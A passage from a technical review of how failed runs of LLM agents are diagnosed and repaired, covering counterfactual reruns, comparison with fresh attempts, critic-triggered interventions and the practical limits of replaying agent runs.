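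Failures can be unstable, as Canale and Soulis found when selecting test runs. The agents failed 124 tasks without technical problems and then attempted each one twice more. Only 78 of the failures were systematic, meaning that the agent failed at least two of the three attempts. Canale and Soulis then restarted each systematic failure five times from before the first irreversible action, leaving that action unchanged. They dropped 16 runs in which at least two of the five continuations succeeded. In the remaining 62, the success rate with the action unchanged averaged 3.5%. On these runs, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points with a single action, though the differences between the models were too uncertain to rank them reliably.

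Liang and colleagues included two other controls when they tried to repair failed runs by web-search agents. One was a completely new attempt. The other resumed the run at the step their detector had chosen, with only a general instruction to reconsider the approach:

| Treatment of the failed run | Kimi-K2.6, 213 runs | Quest-35B, 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| New attempt from the beginning | 9.4% | 5.0% |
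| Resumed with the general instruction | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Resumed with an all-at-once judge's repair | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Resumed with AgentRx's repair | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Resumed with SearchAuditor's repair | 17.4% | 10.3% |

Repairs from SearchAuditor, Liang and colleagues' own system, beat a new attempt by 8 points for one agent and 5 for the other. No other repairs were clearly better than a new attempt. Liang and colleagues suggest that the flawed reasoning still in its log holds a resumed agent back, while a new attempt starts without it. Without the first row, a developer might have credited AgentRx's repairs with rescuing 6% of Kimi's failed runs, when a new attempt rescued more.

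### Help from the edit, and several possible repairs

Even a well-controlled improvement does not prove that the original decision was the fault, because an edit can also supply new help. The model that writes DoVer's edits is given the correct answer. Its prompt tells it not to reveal the answer, but the answer could still influence its advice. In one confirmed case, the browsing agent had been scrolling aimlessly through an archive of NASA pictures. The edit told it to search only 1–7 August 2015 and to look for "city lights" or "horizon". The run then succeeded, which shows that the advice was good, but the same advice might have worked at several earlier or later steps.

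Canale and Soulis restrict this kind of help. The model may replace only one action, and the program deletes free-text fields such as the reason for a refund, so the model cannot pass a plan to the agent. The replacement can still open a document that the agent had overlooked. They therefore describe a high score as evidence that the intervention worked, though it may not have been at the earliest cause of the failure.

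Different edits can also repair the same run. In the flight booking, a correction at either step 2 or step 4 would work. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each repair the same failed task, and they take this as a reason to stop looking for a single faulty step. Two errors can also each prevent success, so that correcting only one has no effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles interacting steps with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over different combinations of changed steps. Its evidence comes from synthetic runs with known causes, which are a much easier test than real logs.

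### The Evaluation Agent's 45 alternatives

Du and colleagues also asked how other decisions would have changed the final result of a machine-learning pipeline. They considered 45 alternatives across five datasets, 15 each for preparing the data, building the model's inputs and choosing the model. The final metrics changed by between −4.9% and +8.3%. Choosing a different model had the largest average effect, at 2.7%, compared with 0.7% for preparing the data differently.

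These numbers probably do not come from real reruns. Du and colleagues describe rerunning the affected stages, but they later write that the implementation used "counterfactual performance simulation". The component took 0.34 milliseconds, which is far too short to train a model. The range therefore illustrates the kind of result such an analysis could produce, but it is weak evidence of how much the decisions mattered.

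The averages are also mislabelled. Du and colleagues call the overall figure of 1.6% an average absolute impact, which would count gains and losses alike as positive. But they report an average of 0.5% across nine alternatives for the Adult Income dataset, where the largest loss (3.5%) and the largest gain (4.7%) alone would bring an absolute average to at least 0.9%. Gains and losses must therefore offset each other in the published averages. When Du and colleagues repeated the simulation 500 times, the absolute changes averaged between 2.35% and 3.56%, depending on the stage.

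Real reruns would not show whether the original decisions were faulty either. An agent's choice of model can be reasonable even if a better one is found later, and when 45 alternatives are compared, some of the best one's lead is usually due to luck.

### Acting on a detector's flags

An operator may want to use flags to correct the agent during a run. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured whether this improves task success. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from the steps of a run whether the run would fail. On new tasks, it had an F1 of 0.96 and an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure with a probability above 0.6, the system either undid the latest action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. Each method used the critic's probabilities with and without calibration, which gave four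 versions:

| Tasks | Agent's model | Success without the critic | Success with the best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

On GAIA, even the best version lowered success for all three models, by 4 to 30 points.

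Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with three quantities. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, p was 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56. Intervention therefore helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of tasks, which it did. The formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points, close to the 4.7 points in the pilot.

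Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot before turning on automatic intervention, but fifty tasks may be too few. The agent solved only about five per run, so the estimate of d depends on a handful of successes.

Most of the damage on HotPotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent had a correct answer and abandoned it. Better prediction would not have helped much. With Qwen-3-8B, the critic at a threshold of 0.6 gave a success rate of 51%, and intervening equally often at random steps gave 49%. Intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail could have raised success by at most 7.7 points, while running the agent twice and always choosing the better result could have added 11 points.

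These interventions were crude because the critic learned to predict failed runs, not to find faulty decisions, so the action the system undid may not have been the mistake. More specific corrections could do better, but a model that can explain failures afterwards can't necessarily correct a run in progress. Canale and Soulis let five models watch runs live and replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been among the best at repairing failed runs afterwards, was the weakest of the five. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower as a live supervisor.

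Qi and colleagues report more encouraging results from giving an agent written guidance before a new attempt. They diagnosed each failed run and repeated the task with that guidance, and average success rose from 78% to 89%. However, they repeated only the failed tasks, so the success rate could not fall, and they list no unguided retry for comparison. In a more convincing second experiment, they collected guidance from failures in a third of the tasks and used it on the other two-thirds. The agent solved 10 more of those 176 tasks, an average gain of 5.7 points, but the sample is too small to estimate the effect precisely.

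### When rerunning is impossible or unsafe

Rerunning requires a saved state for every step where a developer might want to intervene. Ma and colleagues needed about a thousand lines of code and a few days of work to add state saving to AutoGen2, the framework behind their mathematics agents, which had no outside environment to restore. Saving and restoring state is harder in closed systems and in systems where several agents act at the same time.

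The outside world may also have changed since the original run. A web search can return different pages a month later, and a tool may keep information that the log does not show. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore puts checking the accuracy of a reconstructed state before any analysis of causes. If unchanged reruns no longer produce the original tool results, a difference in outcome may come from the environment rather than the changed decision.

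Some actions are unsafe to repeat, such as issuing a refund or sending an e-mail. Rerunning them on the shop's live system could pay the customer twice or send a second message, so the developer needs simulated tools or an isolated copy of the database. Conversations are also hard to rerun, because the log only contains the customer's reply to the agent's original message. If that message is edited, the developer has to simulate the customer, who may then be more patient or better informed than the real one.

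The test can also require too many reruns to be practical. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 35%, a developer needs about 140 reruns of each kind. This is rarely worthwhile for a single failed run, so developers may prefer to test one type of edit on many similar failures. If the tools cannot run, a developer can repeatedly restart the agent just before the flagged decision and record what it proposes without executing it. This shows how often the agent would make the same decision again, but not how the decision affects the outcome.
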